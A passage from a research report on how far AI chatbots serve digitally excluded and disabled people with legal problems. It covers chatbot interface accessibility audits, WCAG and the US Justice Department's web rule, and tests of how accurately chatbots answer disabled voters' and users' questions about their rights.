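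These gains are mostly in finding information, which participants ranked among the most important online tasks and the second hardest, after submitting documents. A chatbot can explain what a portal requires, but the client still has to find the document, photograph it, log in and upload it. An AI agent that operates websites could do more of this if the client can set it up and is willing to give it access to the account. Neither can reassure a client that a solicitor has read the papers, which is what many interviewees most wanted to know.

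A person with no phone, no data or no electricity to charge a phone cannot use a free chatbot. For people who can get online, asking a chatbot a question probably takes about the same skill as using a search engine. In the survey, 64% of respondents could use a search engine without help. The share was 57% among people aged 55 and over, 55% among those who lacked confidence, and 16% among those without home internet. If the comparison holds, about a third of the sample would need someone beside them, such as a relative, to use a chatbot.

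Distrust would also remain. Security was the top worry about online legal services, and a chatbot is useful only to people who tell it about problems such as debt or divorce. Age UK found that among over-65s in England who never go online, 49% blamed their own IT skills, 30% did not trust the internet and 11% thought it too expensive. Making the chatbot free would not help the first two groups, and the third would still have to pay for broadband.

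Chatbots add a new barrier at the fifth of the six steps, judging the answer. When a badly designed portal fails, the user can tell. One interviewee got stuck because the site would not move to the next page without a document, and she did not know which one it wanted. She knew she was stuck and could ring someone. When a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the user sees a clear and friendly reply and has no reason to ring anyone. Some of the people in the M.E.L survey who could not resolve their case might, with a chatbot, have wrongly believed that they had.

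Ofcom found that 89% of adults who use the internet feel confident online, but only 72% feel confident judging whether what they find is accurate. According to Good Things Foundation's *Only 1 in 3 UK adults are 'comfortably online'* (2026), 72% of adults lack confidence in using AI in daily life, and 8 million lack basic digital skills. Low confidence might protect some people by leading them to check with an adviser before they act, but it will put others off altogether.

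Whether a chatbot leaves a digitally excluded client better off depends on what it replaces. Almost any patient explanation would have helped the interviewee who gave up halfway through the forms. Someone whose solicitor used to ring every few days would be worse off with a chatbot instead of the calls. A client who turns to a chatbot instead of a son-in-law who pries regains some privacy but no longer has someone else checking for mistakes.

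### Asking first, and keeping the phone line

Higginson recommends that legal providers ask clients at the outset how confident they are online, offer help before clients request it, and keep phone, post and face-to-face routes as standard. Higginson also recommends that providers write plainly and work with libraries and community groups, but not pass responsibility for the client to these organisations or to the family.

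The survey's evidence for offering help unprompted is weaker than its frequent quotation suggests. Of the 141 people whom the provider had helped in person, 19%, or about 27, received help without asking. A similar share had to ask several times, but most of the rest presumably got help soon after they asked, which is not a bad record. The problem is clients who never ask, and here the interviews are more persuasive than the percentage. One participant explained that it was hard to admit to struggling and said, "If someone had just asked me, I'd have said yes straight away."

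ICAEW's *Tackling digital exclusion* (2025) recommends that firms assess each client's digital confidence at the start of a matter and record it as they would any other vulnerability. It also recommends checking again later, because a client who copes well at first may not after a bereavement, for example. It treats missed online deadlines as a warning sign and argues that this approach can also bring firms more clients.

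Most participants (88%) thought it important that providers offer offline routes, as one would expect from people chosen because they find online services difficult. A stronger argument for these routes is that training will never make everyone able to use online services. Caroline Abrahams, Age UK's charity director, points out in the charity's announcement of its findings (2026) that people who have been good with computers all their lives may lose the ability through illness, or the connection through lack of money. Age UK wants a law to guarantee offline access to all essential services. Higginson thinks legal firms differ too much for a uniform rule, and would instead have regulators set common principles, audit websites and check how clients actually get in touch. Participants were keener on compulsion. When they chose among actions for regulators, requiring non-digital alternatives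 came second, behind making services easy for everyone to use.

The objection to the recommended steps is their cost. Higginson writes that they "are not costly" but gives no costings. Asking a client one more question costs almost nothing, but a staffed phone line costs more, and an advice charity that already turns people away may have to choose between answering the phone and taking on cases. A law firm can pass some of the cost on to clients. It could also let its staff use AI to free up time for calls, so that clients who want to speak to a person still can.

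A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has no local office or caseworkers, so someone else has to provide the offline route. The company also cannot find the most excluded people by asking about digital confidence on the first screen, because they never see it. Someone has to ask them on paper, at a counter or by phone. Age UK notes that some organisations advertise their offline services only online. A phone number in large print on the notice itself would help a tenant like Marian more.

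## Whether disabled people can operate chatbots: an audit of 106 interfaces and the US rule for courts

A person can own a good phone and feel confident online but still fail at the second of the six steps, operating the tool, because the chat window was designed for people who see the screen and use a mouse. Most of the evidence comes from blind people using general-purpose chatbots. Much less research covers people who are deaf or have motor or cognitive disabilities, and hardly any covers tools made for law.

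### How people use a chat window

A sighted person can see a chat window's text box, send button, messages and the small buttons under each reply at a glance. Someone using a screen reader hears these one at a time and moves between them with the keyboard. They can jump straight to a heading or button only if the developer marked it as one in the page's code. Developers often do this with ARIA, a set of hidden labels that tell a screen reader what an element is and does. They can also use ARIA to make part of a page a "live region", where the screen reader reads out whatever changes.

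Chatbots usually display a reply bit by bit as the model produces it, which is hard to convey in sound. Without a live region, the screen reader stays silent and the user has to keep checking for an answer. If the live region is badly made, the screen reader repeats the half-finished text over and over. Users have reported both faults on Claude's website. In *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*, a developer who writes as wiscer (2026) tested the site with NVDA, a free screen reader, and found that nothing announced a finished reply. (The developer makes a browser extension that repairs such faults, and so has some interest in finding them.) Anouk Radix, a blind NVDA user, described the repeated reading of partial text in a comment on the article. She had written a script that stops the repetition and announces each reply once, which she called "what makes claude.ai usable for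 me on a daily basis". Mozilla found that screen readers did not read out replies from Firefox's chat assistant, and fixed the fault in 2026.

*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, a 2026 study, sorted user complaints about AI products for programmers, 262 of which concerned screen readers and similar technology. Users reported buttons that appeared only when a mouse hovered over them and chat replies with no headings to jump to. Silktide, a company that makes accessibility-checking software, describes chatbots in which each new reply leaves the focus, the keyboard's position on the page, somewhere unpredictable, so the user has to work down again from the top of a growing conversation.

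Lost focus is just as bad for people who cannot use a mouse because of tremor, paralysis or arthritis. They may use only a keyboard, a single switch or spoken commands, and saying "click send" works only if the button is named "send" in the code. They also need more time, and a chat that closes after a few idle minutes can erase a half-written account of a dispute.

Many deaf people find a typed chat easier than the phone line they would otherwise have to call. They have difficulty when a feature works only by voice, when the chatbot links to a video without captions, or when it replies in dense written English and their first language is a sign language.

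Long, dense replies are also hard for people with cognitive disabilities. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) summarises a review of chatbot accessibility that recommended plain, literal language and a single focus. The general public has some of the same trouble. In an experiment cited in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that longer dialogue and more information increased people's mental effort and made them more inclined to stop using a chatbot.

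Long chatbot answers take blind people more time to get through than sighted people. For *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people who used AI for help with computer problems. They complained of wordy answers, made-up information and instructions such as "click the green button". A sighted tenant can scan a long reply for a date, but a screen reader set to 180 words a minute takes two and a half minutes to read 450 words, and the date may come at the end. Experienced users run the voice much faster, but someone who lost their sight at 70 probably doesn't. Checking the answer elsewhere is slower too. In earlier research that the paper cites, blind people took an average of 106 seconds to get through search results, and sighted people took about 36.

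### What WCAG asks of a chat window

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, publishes WCAG as a list of testable criteria at three levels. A page conforms at level AA, the usual legal target, if it meets every criterion at levels A and AA. Four criteria in W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1* (2025) bear directly on chat:

- Keyboard (level A): people can do everything on the page from a keyboard.
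- Name, role, value (level A): software can work out what each control is called and what it does.
- Timing adjustable (level A): people can turn off a time limit, lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or extend it at least ten times after a warning, with 20 seconds or more to respond. Limits longer than 20 hours are exempt.
- Status messages (level AA): a screen reader can announce messages about progress, results or errors without moving the focus.

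The last of these is hard to apply to chat because WCAG was not written for conversation. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* explains that "Searching..." and "18 results returned" are status messages, while the list of search results is not. By analogy, "Gemini is typing" is a status message, but the reply itself may not be. The same guidance includes a technique for announcing a running log of updates, which suits a conversation, so a developer could argue either that the reply is a status message or that it isn't.

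Reading level is a criterion only at AAA, the highest conformance level, which W3C advises against requiring for whole websites. A page of university-level legal prose can therefore conform at AA. W3C acknowledges that its editors struggled to agree on criteria for cognitive, language and learning disabilities, and that even AAA pages will not work for everybody.

### The audit of 106 chatbots

Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025), in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, measured how far real chatbots fall short on accessibility. They gathered 322 chatbots from academic papers, technology blogs, industry directories and searches such as "top 10 chatbots in healthcare". They then excluded those that ran only on phones, had closed or failed to load, which left 106. Some filled a whole page and others were small windows in a larger website.

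The researchers used Google's Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights to score each page on accessibility, speed and other qualities, and SiteImprove Accessibility Checker and Microsoft Accessibility Insights to list individual breaches of WCAG. Where an automatic result was unclear, they checked by hand, for instance to see whether the keyboard focus moved in a sensible order.

More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical fault, such as an unlabelled button, a missing ARIA role, a pop-up that assistive technology could not use, or broken keyboard navigation. Missing page structure and misused ARIA roles were the largest problem, but it is unclear how common they were. They affected 45% of chatbots according to the abstract, and made up almost 45% of the faults according to the results section. These figures are not equivalent, because a few chatbots could account for most of the faults.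 Rajmohan and colleagues also describe poor contrast, keyboard traps and invisible focus as common, without giving rates.

Yet the same chatbots averaged about 87 out of 100 for accessibility on both Google tools. Both results can be true because the score is a weighted average of many checks. If a tool ran 25 checks of equal weight, a page that failed three would score 88, even if one of the three was the check for a name on the only button that sends a message. The Google tools' scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.861), but PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse, so the agreement is little evidence that either tool detects the barriers that stop disabled people from using a chatbot.

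These chatbots are not a random sample, and few have anything to do with law. TaxBot probably comes closest. Rajmohan and colleagues ranked ten of the chatbots by the severity of their faults, and TaxBot was one of two with faults that could shut some users out completely. The audit covered only desktop browsers, but many people on low incomes, like the invented tenant Marian, have only a phone. The researchers also did not watch any disabled people use the chatbots.

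### Why scans miss the conversation

An automated scanner loads a page and compares its code with a list of rules. Silktide points out that a chatbot's reply does not exist yet when the scan runs. The scanner can therefore check the text box and the button, but not whether a screen reader will announce the reply, how many keystrokes it will take to reach, or where the keyboard focus will end up. As a result, popular chatbots do well in scans. In one study covered by *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, the scanner WAVE found only three errors on ChatGPT and three on Copilot.

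Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, tested four chatbots with the automated checker Lighthouse, which gave all of them more than 90%. Five accessibility experts then tried to write a question, read the reply, ask a follow-up and copy a reply into another document. Three of the experts were blind and had over 20 years' experience with the screen reader JAWS.

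| | While the reply was coming | When it was ready | Moving between replies | Copying a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announced that it was generating a response | Screen reader read it out | Headings such as "You said" | Button did not identify the reply |
| Copilot | Silence | Screen reader read it out | Headings such as "You said" | Button did not identify the reply |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", but no reading | Headings linked to each question | Button hidden in a menu |
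| Perplexity | "Pending", but only sometimes | No reading | No headings | Button did not identify the reply |

The experts judged all four generally usable, and they could reach every control by keyboard. But going back to a reply, as anyone would want to do after hearing a court deadline, took many keystrokes in all four, and the experts expected less skilled users to struggle.

These results are from 2025, and companies often change their interfaces. In *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* (2026), a July post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, a paying subscriber reported that major features had stopped working with screen readers. This is one person's report, but a chatbot that passes an accessibility test can fail it a few months later.

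Access seems to be improving over the longer term. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans, who said that access had become much better and that this made them more willing to treat the remaining barriers as temporary. Some of those barriers were still basic. For example, one participant could hear an answer but could not find it again to copy it. Dey and colleagues argue that accessibility is a threshold, because a person who cannot operate the interface cannot have a conversation, however good the model is. They recruited people who already used generative AI and favoured the more experienced, so their study, like the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, leaves out those who gave up.

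### Legal websites and legal chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a test of a court or legal aid chatbot with disabled users. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises American courts, has a section on user testing in its guide, *Court Chatbots*, but results from such tests are hard to find.

The Legal Services Corporation's *Access Findings Overview* reports an old assessment of ordinary legal aid websites, which the consultancy EY Intuitive carried out for the corporation. Only 1 of 53 sites fully met Section 508, the federal accessibility guidelines. Most sites offered captions or other ways to take in content. The failures occurred when visitors had to do something, such as fill in a "Contact Us" form with a screen reader. Just over half of the website managers were not sure which level of accessibility they were aiming for. The assessment recommended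 WCAG 2.0, published in 2008, as the next goal, so it describes a much earlier generation of sites.

Some legal organisations now do far better, by their own account. Vermont's legal aid organisations state in *Accessibility of the VTLawHelp.org Website* that people can operate all the site's tools and forms, including its Legal Help Tool, with a screen reader, speech recognition or the keyboard alone. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) published an accessibility report on its online library. Testers inspected the code of nearly every component and tried the site with the keyboard alone and with screen readers. A court could ask for the same checks on a chatbot, along with a test conversation.

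### The Justice Department's rule

American courts have a legal reason to run such checks. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars state and local governments from excluding disabled people from their services, and the Department of Justice has long held that this includes services on the web. In 2024 the department added a technical standard. Its *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024) explains that these governments' web content and mobile apps must usually meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, and it lists state and local courts among its examples of the bodies covered.

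The rule also covers what a government provides through somebody else, and the Department gives the example of a city parking app run by a private company. It would cover a chatbot that a court licenses from a supplier in the same way. A state that pays a charity to provide a public service must make sure that the charity complies with Title II. The rule does not cover a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public on its own behalf, because the company is not a government. In 2017 the Department withdrew its planned web rules for both governments and businesses, and in 2023 it revived the one for governments.

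The rule exempts archived material, old documents, posts by members of the public, old social media posts, and password-protected documents about a particular person. Old documents are not exempt if people still use them to apply for or take part in a service. NCSC's *FAQs about court digital accessibility* explains that a court form still in use must therefore meet the standard, whatever its age. A scanned form does not automatically meet it, because a screen reader cannot read the text in an image until other software has extracted it. A court chatbot could therefore explain an eviction correctly but link to a form that a blind tenant cannot fill in.

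NCSC advises that courts typically do not have to make litigants' filings accessible, so the landlord's complaint, which the tenant most needs to read, may reach her as a scan she cannot read. Under the ADA she can ask for a version she can read, and the Department suggests that a court could meet its duty by providing one quickly. Governments also need not take steps that would fundamentally alter a service or place an undue burden on them.

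### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Governments serving 50,000 people or more were due to comply from 24 April 2026. On 20 April, the Department of Justice (2026) postponed this deadline to 26 April 2027 and the deadline for smaller governments and special districts to 26 April 2028. It did not ask for comments before making the change, but accepted them until 22 June.

The Department's main reason was that it had overestimated the staff and technology available. It described requests from associations of universities and schools, from the Small Business Administration's advocacy office for small governments, and from a congressman worried about scientific material. It had expected technology to make compliance easier, but concluded that generative AI still could not reliably repair inaccessible content in bulk, and that governments were using AI to produce new content that might also be inaccessible.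 It also feared lawsuits, because disabled people can sue under Title II for court orders and lawyers' fees.

Another reason was that the Department thought governments lacked fair notice of what they had to do, because WCAG links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time. This reason is fairly weak, since the rule adopts a fixed version of WCAG from 2018, and W3C states in the guidelines that explanatory material does not create requirements.

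A group of accessibility organisations had urged the government not to delay, arguing that even complex technology can be accessible if its makers address accessibility from the start, and that a delay would penalise institutions that had done the work. A disability advocacy organisation added that the rule was already a compromise, reached after 14 years of consideration, and that the undue-burden defence protected governments that faced real difficulty. The Department replied that a product may be fixable but not by the deadline, that the delay takes nothing from those who already comply, and that governments should not have to rely on a defence in court.

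The Department's argument has some merit for old documents and course materials, because small governments have few staff to repair thousands of files. It is much weaker for a chatbot that a court has yet to buy, because nothing needs repairing and the court can require accessibility in the contract.

The Department estimates that the delay saves governments $2.775 billion in present value. At its 7% discount rate, governments would have spent the equivalent of $15.84 billion on setting up in the first year and $1.74 billion on upkeep in the second. They now spend nothing in the first year and $14.80 billion in the second, and later years are the same, so the saving in billions is

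(15.84 + 1.74) − 14.80 ≈ 2.8.

It could not put a figure on what disabled people lose in the meantime. That loss is probably large, since its earlier analysis projected that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by an average of $1.3 billion a year, even with the later deadlines.

Title II still applies during the delay, but the Department accepts that a disabled person may have to request an accessible version of a document and wait for it. If Marian has five days to answer a notice, a copy that takes a week will arrive too late. The Department is also considering changes to the substance of the rule, so courts may eventually have to meet a different standard.

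### Meeting the standard and failing the user

A court chatbot could be very hard to use without clearly breaching the standard, WCAG at level AA. In one hypothetical design, the keyboard reaches every control, but the latest reply is 40 keystrokes from the typing box. Twelve buttons each have the valid name "Copy", but none is tied to a particular reply. The screen reader announces "Reply ready", but the user still has to find the reply. The chat closes after two minutes without typing unless the user responds to a warning, and it allows ten extensions of two minutes each, so someone who types with one switch has at most 22 minutes to describe an eviction. The reply is 600 words of legal prose.

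Published accessibility conformance statements are little help in judging whether disabled people can operate chatbots. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) found none for ChatGPT, one for Claude's iPhone app for businesses, and one in which Google reports that Gemini's interface conforms to WCAG 2.2. These statements cover the interface but not what the model writes.

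What the model writes can also breach WCAG. For example, "Click the green button" may fail a level A criterion against instructions that depend only on shape, colour or position. But the model may answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor would have to sample many conversations and decide how many bad replies amount to a failure. Silktide says there is no agreed method for this. WCAG also does not test whether an answer is correct, even when a disabled person asks about their own rights.

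Automated scans can also report harmless faults. In Leporini and colleagues' test, WAVE reported missing labels on the form controls of every chatbot except Gemini, and some of Lighthouse's warnings concerned hidden elements, but the experts still completed all three tasks. A court that relied on scans alone could spend its money fixing harmless faults and leave the silent replies unfixed.

### Remedies

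The most detailed guide for developers is a playbook on accessible chatbots from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It ends with a 68-question *Self Assessment Checklist*, which overlaps with WCAG but covers conversation in more depth. Developers can use it to check whether the screen reader announces each new message and whether the focus lands on the latest one. Other questions cover whether the chatbot can cope with typing errors and speech recognition mistakes, whether it offers choices or passes the user to a person when it does not understand, and whether the pages it links to are accessible.

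Some of the questions, such as whether the user can see a list of valid commands, suit older chatbots with a fixed script. Others are harder to answer for generative AI. For example, a team that wrote every message in advance can confirm that they all use literal language, but a team using a language model can only instruct the model to do so and then check samples.

Developers already know how to fix most of the interface faults. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page that a small team built for one experiment and revised with a blind co-author. On that page, a screen reader announces "AI is thinking" and then reads out the reply. Each message has a heading and a hidden label for the speaker, every control has a name, and users keep their place when new text appears. Since a small team could do this, it is hard to excuse a large company for releasing a chatbot whose replies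 screen readers don't announce.

Scans would not have replaced the co-author, and the New Zealand Government's *Accessibility and GenAI* advises agencies to test with disabled people as well as build to accessibility standards. The choice of testers matters. Leporini's blind experts had used screen readers for two decades. NCSC reports that the Massachusetts courts have worked with law schools to train students to test forms with a screen reader. This is cheap and will catch many faults, but the students can look at the screen when they get lost. Neither group resembles a 76-year-old who began using a screen reader last year. MITRE's checklist includes testing with people of different ages and incomes, and with some who have more than one disability, which is common. In a survey by the consultancy Intopia of people in Australia and New Zealand, many of whom used assistive technology, 49%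 of disabled respondents had two or more conditions.

Dey and colleagues propose that a chatbot should tell the user, in a form a screen reader can convey, when it is still working, when it has failed and when it is unsure. They also propose a more cautious mode for medical, financial and other serious questions, which should include legal ones. These measures are limited because a model can be confident and wrong, so the absence of a warning does not mean an answer is right.

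A voice mode helps people who cannot type or read easily. But a list of dates or an address is hard to take in by ear, and a tenant in a shared flat may not want to discuss her arrears aloud. Voice also excludes deaf people, and others whose speech the software cannot follow, unless the same service works in text. MITRE's standard is that people should get the same content and be able to do the same tasks by voice or text.

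Plain language could be the easiest remedy for generative AI to provide, since users can ask for a shorter or simpler version as often as they like. A court could also make the short version the default. But the model may cut details that the reader needs. For example, "You have five days to respond" is easier to read without a note on whether weekends count, though a tenant may need to know that. People with cognitive disabilities would be the right people to test such summaries, but accessibility work on chatbots has mostly focused on blindness.

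AI sign-language tools, which turn signing into text or show an animated figure that signs, need more caution than the other remedies. There are more than 300 sign languages, and a tool trained on one usually works badly for another. The tools tend to simplify and lose meaning that a fluent signer would convey. Developers have often built them with little or no involvement from Deaf people, many of whom distrust them. They might be good enough for simple information such as courthouse opening hours, but a Deaf person needs access to a qualified human interpreter for legal advice or a hearing. A tool that misreads a sign may carry on with the wrong word instead of asking the person to repeat it, as an interpreter can, and a litigant who does not read English easily may never find out.

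## What chatbots tell disabled people about their rights: the voting test

A person who can operate a chatbot still needs a correct answer from it, the fourth of the six steps. The fullest test of what chatbots tell disabled people about their rights concerns voting in the United States. Correct answers are difficult to give on this subject because federal law entitles disabled people to an accessible vote, but each state decides what that means in practice. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) lists 13 states that let some disabled voters return a ballot by email, fax or website. Curbside voting, in which a poll worker brings the ballot out to the voter's car, is available in 27 states and Washington, D.C.

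### The test of July 2024

Linzer and colleagues ran the test for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation that works on civil rights and technology. On 18 July 2024 they put 77 questions to five models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70b. (The news outlet Proof News, which supplied the testing software, lists the last model as Llama 3 in its article *AI Models Provide Inaccurate Information to Voters with Disabilities*, but CDT's report lists Llama 2.) The developers have since replaced all five models several times, so the results show how chatbots performed in 2024, not how they perform today.

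Disability rights organisations helped to develop the questions. Most were written as if by a voter in a named place, such as a wheelchair user in Birmingham, Alabama, asking whether someone can bring a ballot to the car. Others concerned absentee ballots, help with marking a ballot, sources of reliable information, and guardianship, in which a court gives someone else the power to make a person's decisions and may take away that person's right to vote. A final group was written as if by people who wanted to stop disabled people from voting, and CDT left these out of its percentages.

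At least one elections expert and one expert on disability and technology reviewed every answer. The first reviewer scored each answer alone, and a second or third colleague then checked the score. They called an answer insufficient if it contained false information, left out a key fact, was so long or badly ordered that it could mislead, or did not really answer the question.

The reviewers found at least one fault in 61% of the answers. The most common fault was false information, which appeared in 38% of answers. In 25% of answers, a fault could discourage or prevent someone from voting. Every model hallucinated at least once. CDT counted at least 24 hallucinations, including a made-up law called the "Military Postal Voting Act" and a made-up voting machine.

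The 25% is probably the most useful of these figures, because the other two include trivial faults. A broken web link counted as false information. A response that only sent the voter to an official source could count as insufficient, although CDT recommends that chatbots send voters to such sources. Gemini gave no meaningful answer to 49% of the questions, but it had the lowest rate of false information, at 26%. The rates for GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral were 35%, 40% and 43%. Llama's rate was 59%, but the software returned only 22 of Llama's answers.

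Results also varied by subject. Answers about who may help a voter fill in or return a ballot were among the best, with faults in 11 of 35, while those about absentee voting were among the worst, with false information in 11 of 17.

### What a voter would have lost

Gemini recommended an organisation called "Disability Rights Utah", which CDT judged in 2024 not to exist. The name was plausible because many states have a federally mandated advocacy body for disabled people with a name of this form. Someone in Utah who searched for it would have found no website or phone number. They might have concluded that no help was available and never found the state's real advocacy body. But they would have known that something was wrong, and with a few weeks to spare they could have asked elsewhere.

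The wrong answers about curbside voting were more dangerous because they came with no such warning. Mixtral, GPT-4, Claude and Llama all gave answers that described curbside voting as legal in Alabama, which had banned it in 2021. The wheelchair user in Birmingham would have learned of the ban outside the polling place on election day, probably too late to get an absentee ballot.

When a chatbot wrongly tells voters that an option does not exist, the error may go unnoticed. Mixtral and GPT-4 wrongly answered that Louisiana does not offer electronic absentee ballots, which disabled voters there can receive by email. A blind voter who believed this might have asked a relative to mark a paper ballot, giving up a secret vote without knowing there was an alternative.

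At least 24 answers stated the law correctly but were still misleading, because they said that polling places must be accessible without adding that many are not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 167 polling places during the 2016 election and found at least one impediment at 83% of them. A voter who knows this can ring ahead or vote by post. The same problem arises in housing and employment law, where tenants and workers also need to know what to do when a landlord or employer ignores the law.

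### What the test could not show

CDT did not ask matching questions for voters without disabilities, so its results cannot show that disabled people got worse answers than others. It cites an earlier test, from February 2024, in which reviewers rated responses from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral to general questions about elections and found half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. The two sets of reviewers may have had different standards, but the comparison gives no sign that questions about disability drew worse answers. CDT bases its argument that disabled voters are at greater risk mainly on the consequences of bad answers, because the rules for these voters are more complicated and someone who struggled to arrange transport to one polling place can't easily try another.

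The test also differed from ordinary use. The software reached the models through developer interfaces, as a Google spokesperson pointed out to Proof News. Anthropic's spokesperson said Claude had no internet access. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Many chatbots now search the web, which should prevent some of the out-of-date answers.

### Tests since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with disabled voters' questions. The nearest follow-up is States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI answered common voter questions before the 2026 midterm elections. It found that accuracy was improving but that answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers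 about elections. That is close to CDT's 38%, but Forum AI was testing how chatbots handle news, so the similar figures don't mean that chatbots have not improved.

There also seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of the questions that disabled people themselves would ask about disability benefits, adjustments at work or discrimination. Several tests come close:

- *HireWatch* (2026) tests models on American employment law, including the ban on asking job applicants whether they have a disability, but from the employer's side.
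- *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) includes questions, drawn from American case law, about when the law permits or requires different treatment of different groups.
- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave eight models the text of British citizenship rules and an applicant's details, and found that they had trouble when one exemption led to another.
- *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) covers eligibility for 50 American benefits, but its subject is how answers change with the user's way of writing.

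The citizenship test is probably the most relevant to benefits, because benefit rules also have many exemptions. Two of the requirements it covers, knowledge of English and of life in the UK, exempt people aged 65 or over and people who cannot meet them because of a long-term condition.

Discrimination law is also harder to test than voting. A researcher can look up whether Alabama allows curbside voting. But when nine lawyers checked the answer key for *HireWatch*, they disagreed about some items, mainly over whether asking a certain question is illegal in itself or only evidence of an intent to discriminate. A test of advice for disabled workers would need several lawyers for each question, which may be partly why nobody has published one.

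### AccessEval: the same question with a disability added

Three researchers at Oracle designed the benchmark *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) to make the comparison that CDT did not. They used GPT-4o to help write 234 questions that do not mention disability, then made nine versions of each, one for each type of disability. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became a question about children with vision impairments. They put the resulting 2,106 pairs to 21 models.

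They scored each answer in three ways. One program counted positive and negative words, and another classified how favourably the answer portrayed people. A third model, acting as a judge, rated relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of human reviewers (a rank correlation of 0.84). A pair counted as a decline if

score without disability − score with disability ≥ 5% of the score without disability.

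By the judge's ratings, 29% of pairs declined for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o, with a range of 23% to 57% across the 21 models. Among types of disability, questions about speech impairments had the highest share of declines, at 48%. Tone worsened most for hearing impairments, in 67% of pairs. Some errors were mix-ups, such as suggesting captions for blind people or a screen reader for deaf people. One answer included a non-existent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but their tone was no better.

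These percentages show how often answers got worse, not by how much, and a drop from 9 to 8 is enough to count. Some declines would also happen by chance. If two equally good answers received the same score half the time, the disability version would score lower in a quarter of all pairs even without any bias. Panda and colleagues' significance tests do show a real average decline, but disability accounts for fewer of the declines than the percentages suggest.

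The design also doesn't separate bias from the difficulty of the question. Supporting a blind child's education takes more specialised knowledge than supporting a child's education in general, so even a fair model might do worse on it. A program that counts negative words may also mark down any answer that has to mention hearing loss.

AccessEval covers six subjects, but not law. In finance, the closest subject, the judge's ratings fell in 40% of pairs. The errors would matter in law because a worker who asked for the wrong kind of equipment after a mix-up could waste a request to an employer. The law gives disabled people extra rights, so a legal version of the test would need questions whose correct answer changes when a disability is added. A model that gave the same answer with and without the disability would be wrong, even if it was polite.

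Chatbots can also leave people out by answering general questions with only some disabilities in mind. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible. Depending on the model, answers covered an average of 44% to 64% of nine types of disability. Vision, hearing and mobility came up most often, while speech rarely appeared in more than 30% of a model's answers. So someone with a stammer who asks what adjustments employers make may get a list of ramps and screen readers unless they mention the stammer.

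### Early users with reservations

Disabled people use AI despite these faults. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) describes them as early and intensive users of language models. The research it cites consists mainly of interviews and researchers' accounts of their own use, so it shows how keen users use these models, but not how common such users are. It also has little to do with law.

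Some of the benefits disabled people get from generative AI would carry over to legal problems. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 20 disabled Americans, 17 of whom used generative AI. One participant, whose professors had reprimanded them for unprofessional emails, now had ChatGPT rewrite each message. A deaf student used AI to transcribe classes because the school provided no transcription. Another participant valued help from people but said that getting it made her "feel more disabled". For the same reasons, someone might ask a chatbot about a benefits form before asking a relative or an adviser.

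None of the participants trusted AI unconditionally, and many used it because the alternatives were worse. They worried about errors, companies selling their data, and the cost of paid versions. Some trusted AI only when little was at stake, which would rule out using it for most legal problems. One blind man did not use it for private documents because he could not know what a document contained until someone had read it. He sometimes asked a person he trusted instead.

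Distrusting a chatbot protects people only if they can check its answers. Taheri and colleagues found that five of the 12 disabled adults they interviewed checked accessibility-related answers before relying on them, most often by asking a sighted person they trusted. People with no one to ask have to accept the risk or do without the answer. Both studies recruited through disability organisations and online networks, and Taheri and colleagues' participants were experienced with technology, so other disabled people may find checking even harder.

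### What a legal question requires people to reveal

A chatbot needs some reason to mention rights that depend on a disability. Marian, the invented tenant with low vision, might ask how to answer an eviction notice and get a sound general reply. If she also mentioned her sight, the reply could add that she may ask the court for papers she can read. A lawyer or legal aid office could ask about her sight, but chatbots generally do not. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants said, "I tell people when they ask."

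When asked what they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis, such as a request for wheelchair-accessible places or for text without stray punctuation that a screen reader would read out. Giving only an instruction protects privacy and usually works for everyday tasks. It may also be enough for a first legal question, because American disability discrimination law depends largely on how far a condition limits a person's activities. It is unlikely to be enough for a disability benefits claim, which needs medical evidence.

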